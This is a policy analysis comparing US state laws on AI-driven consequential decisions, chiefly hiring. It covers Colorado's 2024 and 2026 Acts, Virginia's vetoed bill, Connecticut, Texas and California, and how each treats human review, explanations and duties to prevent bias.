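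The 2026 Act also replaces the 2024 Act's defense, which protected companies that found their own mistakes, with a 60-day cure period. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must notify it and wait 60 days before suing. He can skip this step if the violation was knowing or repeated, and the cure provision expires in 2030. A company can now benefit even if it waits for the attorney general to find its mistake.

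### Who can enforce the law

Only the attorney general can enforce these requirements, so an applicant who never receives her explanation cannot sue for it. But both Acts left existing rights in place, so she can still bring a discrimination claim under other laws, possibly using information from the employer's notice.

GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, also gives $20,000 per violation as the ceiling for the new law. Colorado's consumer protection law counts each affected consumer as a separate violation, so an employer that sent no explanations to 120 rejected applicants could in theory owe $2.4 million. That is still much less than the EU's maximum, and it depends on the attorney general having time for the case. For the 2026–27 budget year, which includes the law's first six months, the Colorado General Assembly gave his department $46,190 for the new law, assuming the work would need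 0.4 of an employee.

### The attorney general's rules

The proposed rules would restore some of what the legislature removed. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026), the August draft would require employers and other deployers to give the specific principal reasons for an adverse outcome, along with the data, inferences, scores or missing information that led to it. The 2026 Act no longer mentions principal reasons. The draft also covers what Byte Back (2026), a law blog, calls "midstream developers", presumably including a firm that builds a résumé screener on another company's model.

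Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects to having to name each source of data, including individual data brokers, and argues that the law requires only categories. But the law requires "types, categories, and sources of personal data", where "categories" refers to the data and sources are a separate item. The Chamber has a stronger argument against presuming that a deployer knows where its vendor got the data, because the statute limits this disclosure to what the developer has passed on.

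The October draft would also let people see their final score or rank, which Crenshaw warns they could use to reverse-engineer the model. One applicant could learn very little from a single score, although a group that pooled thousands of scores might learn more.

On human review, the August draft emphasized the reviewer's independence and authority to overturn the result, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) explains. Crenshaw calls the October version too prescriptive and says the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the power to override the result. Crenshaw omits the statute's requirements that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

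A drafting error may cause more trouble than any of these disputes. The legislature made a few provisions take effect as soon as Polis signed the bill, including the orders to write rules on explanations and individual rights. It apparently meant to include the power to define "materially influence", in section 6-1-1706(5), but the bill instead lists subsection (6), which covers adding parties to lawsuits. Subsection (5) therefore does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) also cites the 2024 Act's rulemaking power as authority for its draft, which may solve the problem.

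### Retreat or refinement

Business commentators mostly like the new statute. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) calls it "narrower and more practical", and PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that it moves attention from the technology to real-world outcomes. The PYMNTS claim is hard to accept, because the 2024 Act required companies to look for discriminatory outcomes and try to prevent them, while the new statute requires them to explain adverse outcomes.

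Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups asked the attorney general at the October hearing to reconsider the rules, citing possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply. The Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay joined EPIC in asking for stronger rules. Stronger rules could give rejected applicants better explanations and more careful reviews, but they probably could not restore the duty to prevent discrimination, because the legislature removed it from the statute.

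## What other states took from the design

Virginia's legislature is the only other one known to have passed a broad bill modeled on Colorado's 2024 Act, and the governor vetoed it. Connecticut and Texas began with similar bills but enacted much narrower laws. California wrote its rules separately, and Colorado has since moved towards them.

Shared wording does not prove that a state copied Colorado's law. Colorado took most of its framework from Connecticut's 2024 bill, parts of the text resemble EU law, and lawmakers in several states were exchanging ideas and drafts. Virginia could have taken the same phrase from any of these sources.

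### Virginia's bill and the veto

Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate in Virginia who sat with Rodriguez on the multistate group's steering committee, sponsored House Bill 2094 in 2025. The bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), has the same core as Colorado's 2024 Act, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk program and the impact assessment. It also has the exception for expanding an applicant pool to increase diversity, which xAI later attacked in Colorado.

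National Law Review describes Virginia's bill as based on both Colorado's Act and a model bill from the multistate group. The text does point to a source besides Colorado, since it exempted all four kinds of minor task that the EU exempts, while Colorado had included only two. The bill also required developers of high-risk generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images and video. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the drafters took this part from the EU.

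Virginia's bill also lacks Colorado's addition to the Connecticut framework, the duty to tell the attorney general about credible reports of discrimination. Colorado may have influenced Virginia more by showing that such a bill could pass than by providing text to copy.

The biggest change was to the coverage test. Virginia kept the term "substantial factor" but counted AI output only if it was the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning someone used it without human review or "meaningful consideration by a human". The system also had to be "specifically intended" for that role. In the hiring example, the law would probably have covered the tool if the recruiter interviewed everyone above the cut-off, unless the vendor had designed it only to aid human judgment. It would not have covered the tool if the recruiter read all 200 applications and used scores to break ties.

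It is unclear whether the law would have covered the tool if the recruiter had glanced at each application and then followed the score. The definition could mean that any human involvement takes the tool outside the law, in which case a glance is enough, or that only meaningful involvement does.

Virginia's bill also made some less obvious concessions. A rejected applicant could demand reasons, a correction or an appeal only if the decision used personal data beyond what she had given the employer, so she had none of these rights if the tool scored only her résumé. The bill added decisions about parole and marital status to the list of consequential decisions, but it did not apply to government bodies, which make nearly all such decisions. Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025) notes that the state was preparing separate legislation for them. Ogletree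 Deakins reads the bill as covering job applicants but perhaps not current employees.

The bill also exempted regulated insurers, treated many regulated banks as compliant and let the attorney general offer companies 45 days to fix a violation. The maximum penalty was $1,000 plus legal costs for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for a willful one. For 120 ordinary violations, the maximum penalty would have been $120,000, compared with $2.4 million in Colorado.

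These concessions won little support. The House passed the bill 51 to 47 and the Senate 21 to 19, according to Plural Policy's *HB 2094* (2025). The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA State AI & Privacy Update #4* (2025) called the bill "full of loopholes", while the US Chamber of Commerce urged a veto. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) reports that consumer groups appeared to welcome the veto.

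Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, and the House sustained the veto on 2 April. In his message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), he argued that the bill would stifle a fast-moving industry and be especially hard on small firms, and that existing laws already protect consumers from discrimination.

Youngkin had a point about small firms. Davis Polk (2025) notes that the bill had no small-business exemption, whereas Colorado's Act excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from much of the paperwork. But a small employer in Virginia could have avoided the law by having someone properly consider each application. His point about existing law is weaker, because discrimination law mostly helps people after they have been harmed, and the bill would have required companies to look for discrimination before then.

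Maldonado replied that the bill would have kept anyone from using AI to discriminate in housing, health care, education and other areas. That overstates the bill's reach, since it would have given a landlord no duties to tenants if he gave each AI recommendation real thought. She had offered to keep improving the bill before it took effect in July 2026, and promised to try again.

Her chances seemed to improve in November 2025, when Democrats won the governorship. She told Fisher Phillips that she would bring back a version limited to health care (*Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, 2025). But in 2026 the legislature dropped most AI bills or held them until 2027, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026). One of these bills would have required health insurers to disclose their use of AI in deciding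 claims. President Trump had threatened in a December 2025 order to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and Virginia had almost $1.5 billion at stake.

Another reason besides federal pressure was that Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, thought many of the bills were premature and technically unsound.

### Connecticut's three attempts

Maroney's original bill died on 8 May 2024, the day Colorado's legislature passed its own version. *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), from Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, records that the bill passed the Senate 24–12 on party lines. The House never voted on it because Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, had said he would veto it. According to Fortune (2024), Lamont told reporters that he did not want Connecticut to go first or alone, and that states should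 act "as a collective".

By 2025 Colorado had gone first, but Lamont still objected. CT Mirror (2025) reports that his chief innovation officer said a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first few to regulate AI. Maroney tried to meet the governor's concerns by weakening the bill. He replaced the duty to prevent discrimination with an incentive that protected companies from punitive damages if they followed a recognized risk framework. Then, hours before the Senate vote, he removed the discrimination sections, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*.

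According to News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*, Gary Winfield, a Democratic senator, voted for what was left of the bill but told colleagues that it had a "glaring hole". Although Maroney had given up the central part of his bill, the House again declined to vote on it. A separate privacy law that year gave people a right to opt out of some automated decisions and to question the results.

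The third attempt succeeded when Lamont signed Senate Bill 5 in late May 2026, two weeks after Polis signed Colorado's replacement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes a 39-section law with separate rules for companion chatbots, social media, AI-generated content and employment. The law's rules on automated decisions cover only employment and omit housing, credit, insurance and health care, which Colorado's original act covered.

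From 1 October 2027, a Connecticut employer must tell applicants before the decision that it is using a tool, what the tool is for, what data it uses and how it will assess that data. The vendor must give the employer the information it needs to do this. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out that the law requires no risk assessments and never uses the term "algorithmic discrimination". The Forum's account of the employment rules also lists no right to an explanation after a rejection or to a human review. Colorado kept both in some form.

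Connecticut did keep a weaker incentive to test for bias. Under its law, using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination complaint, but a court or the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. In the hiring example, the employer does not have to compare the two groups' interview rates, but if an applicant from group B sues, an employer that tested the tool and corrected it will be in a better position than one that did not test it.

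The wording suggests another common source. According to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, both 2026 laws regulate technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to generate outputs such as predictions, rankings and scores. California's rules already contained nearly the same phrase, although either state could have copied the other, since their legislatures were working at the same time.

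### Texas and the intent test

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, also sat on the multistate group's steering committee. His first bill, House Bill 1709, combined Colorado's approach to high-risk systems with a list of banned uses modeled on the EU's. In March 2025 he replaced it with House Bill 149, which at first dealt mainly with government use of AI, political viewpoint discrimination and incitement to crime.

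The enacted version of House Bill 149, in effect since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class. Under the law, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. When Polis signed the 2024 Act, he asked Colorado's legislature for a similar focus on intent.

Suppose the employer in the hiring example is in Texas, and its tool favors group A by rewarding an unbroken work history. However large the gap, the employer has broken this law only if someone meant to exclude group B, for example if emails show that a manager chose the tool for that purpose.

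The harder case is an employer that notices the gap between groups and keeps the tool because it is cheap. In constitutional cases, the US Supreme Court has required proof that someone acted because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts apply that test to House Bill 149, this employer is probably safe from liability too. An applicant could still bring a disparate-impact claim under federal employment law, but the Texas law does not require a private employer to tell her that software scored her, so she may never know there is anything to challenge.

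The law kept a few parts of the older design. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has a defense if it finds its own violation through testing, or through internal review while following a recognized risk framework. But the maximum penalty for a violation that cannot be fixed is $200,000, ten times Colorado's, though the prohibited conduct is very hard to prove.

### California's rules

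California's rules on automated decisions come from its privacy agency and are due to apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's 2026 Act. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

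California's test resembles Virginia's "principal basis" test but is much clearer. California's rules would cover the tool if a recruiter only glances at each application, because the recruiter is not involved enough in the decision. The tool falls outside the rules if the recruiter reads the applications carefully and uses the score as one consideration.

Once the rules apply, they require more than Colorado's new law in some respects. The business must write a risk assessment, which Colorado no longer requires, and generally let people opt out of the automated decision. An employer can refuse opt-outs from hiring decisions if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception has good reason to investigate the gap between groups A and B. Employers can also avoid offering opt-outs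 by letting applicants appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

Colorado's 2026 Act adopted California's term "automated decision-making technology" and much of California's definition, but its "more than trivial" threshold is lower. The October draft of Colorado's rules would remove much of that difference by letting employers avoid coverage if they show human review much like the kind that takes a tool outside California's rules.

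The table shows how each measure applies to the recruiter who follows the cut-off and to the one who reads everything and uses scores only to break ties.

| Measure | Status | Follows the cut-off | Breaks ties | Employer's duty to look for unintended bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado 2024 Act | Repealed before it took effect | Covered | Covered | Yes |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Vetoed in 2025 | Probably covered | Not covered | Yes |
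| Texas HB 149 | In force | Violation only with intent | Violation only with intent | No |
| California rules | Due January 2027 | Covered | Not covered | Risk assessment |
| Colorado 2026 Act | Due January 2027 | Covered | Only if the score affected the result | No |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Notices from October 2027 | Covered | Arguable | No |

### How many states tried

In 2025, lawmakers in 16 states besides Virginia and Texas introduced algorithmic discrimination bills, according to a count by the government affairs firm MultiState that Pluribus News reported. By late March the bills in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont were dead or appeared to be, and Connecticut's failed in June. New York's bill was still at the introduction stage in February 2026, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). None of the 16 states is known to have passed a law like Colorado's.

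Legislatures were still willing to regulate AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* counts over 1,200 AI-related state bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, blamed the early failures on short sessions and budget crises. That was plausible in March 2025, but it does not explain why Connecticut and Colorado later passed AI laws without a duty to prevent discrimination.

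### The dispute over coordinated bills

In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2025, Dean W. Ball, a critic of AI regulation, listed ten states considering laws similar to Colorado's. He thought these bills were bringing European law to the United States. He pointed out that nearly every legislator on the multistate group's steering committee had introduced one, often with identical language, and he doubted that the Future of Privacy Forum had been an entirely neutral facilitator.

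Ball's best evidence is the list of exempt tasks, which Virginia took almost word for word from the EU. But exemptions make a law narrower, so this shows that Virginia borrowed some of Europe's limits as well as its obligations. His comparison of impact assessments is less persuasive. The two sets of requirements cover some of the same subjects in mostly different wording, and the EU's do not apply to ordinary private employers.

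CSIS argues that the state bills differ from the EU's law far more than they resemble it. Under the EU's law, a company with ten high-risk systems must make each one meet technical standards, whereas Virginia's bill regulated companies' conduct and set no such standards for their products. This difference also weakens Ball's cost estimate. He used a European projection that compliance could add up to 17% to AI spending as a rough guide to the state bills, which lacked most of the duties behind that figure.

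Ball also warned that some state bills could be worse than the EU's law because they imposed liability for negligence and, in Virginia and New Mexico, let individuals sue. The version that Virginia passed explicitly gave individuals no right to sue. More broadly, he thinks companies often discover bias in testing and existing law can deal with the rest, so extra prevention isn't worth the paperwork. Nobody has tested that claim against the Colorado model, because no state ever put the model's duty of care into effect.

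The lawmakers had been open about working together. In December 2024 more than 60 of them, including Rodriguez, Maroney, Maldonado and Capriglione, signed an open letter published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They said they planned to release draft model bills by early January. The R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation* still objected that over 200 unnamed lawmakers were meeting in private. The complaint had a basis, since the Forum's public list named only the steering committee.

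The Future of Privacy Forum withdrew from the group on 25 February 2025, within weeks of Ball's essay. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, denied that it was importing European regulation and said that misperceptions about the group could damage its non-partisan reputation. He also said the Forum had played no part in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had developed with a conservative think tank. That answers the charge that the Forum wrote the bill, but Capriglione could still have used ideas or text from other members of the group.

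In April 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked whether the withdrawal was connected to President Trump's order ending "equity-related" federal grants, and whether Biden administration grants had influenced the Forum's work with states. Polonetsky had already said that no federal grant paid for that work. In his letter, Cruz demanded documents but offered no evidence that a federal grant had funded it.

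Polonetsky defended the group by saying it helped states avoid a patchwork of conflicting laws. Lamont had cited the same concern in opposing Maroney's bill. Shared drafts could have helped if legislatures had passed them unchanged, but each state amended the most important part, the definition of "substantial factor." In Colorado's 2024 Act, the term meant output capable of altering a decision. In Virginia's bill it meant the principal basis for a decision, and in Connecticut's 2026 law it meant something that "meaningfully alters" the outcome. An employer using the same tool in all three states would have had to apply a different test in each.
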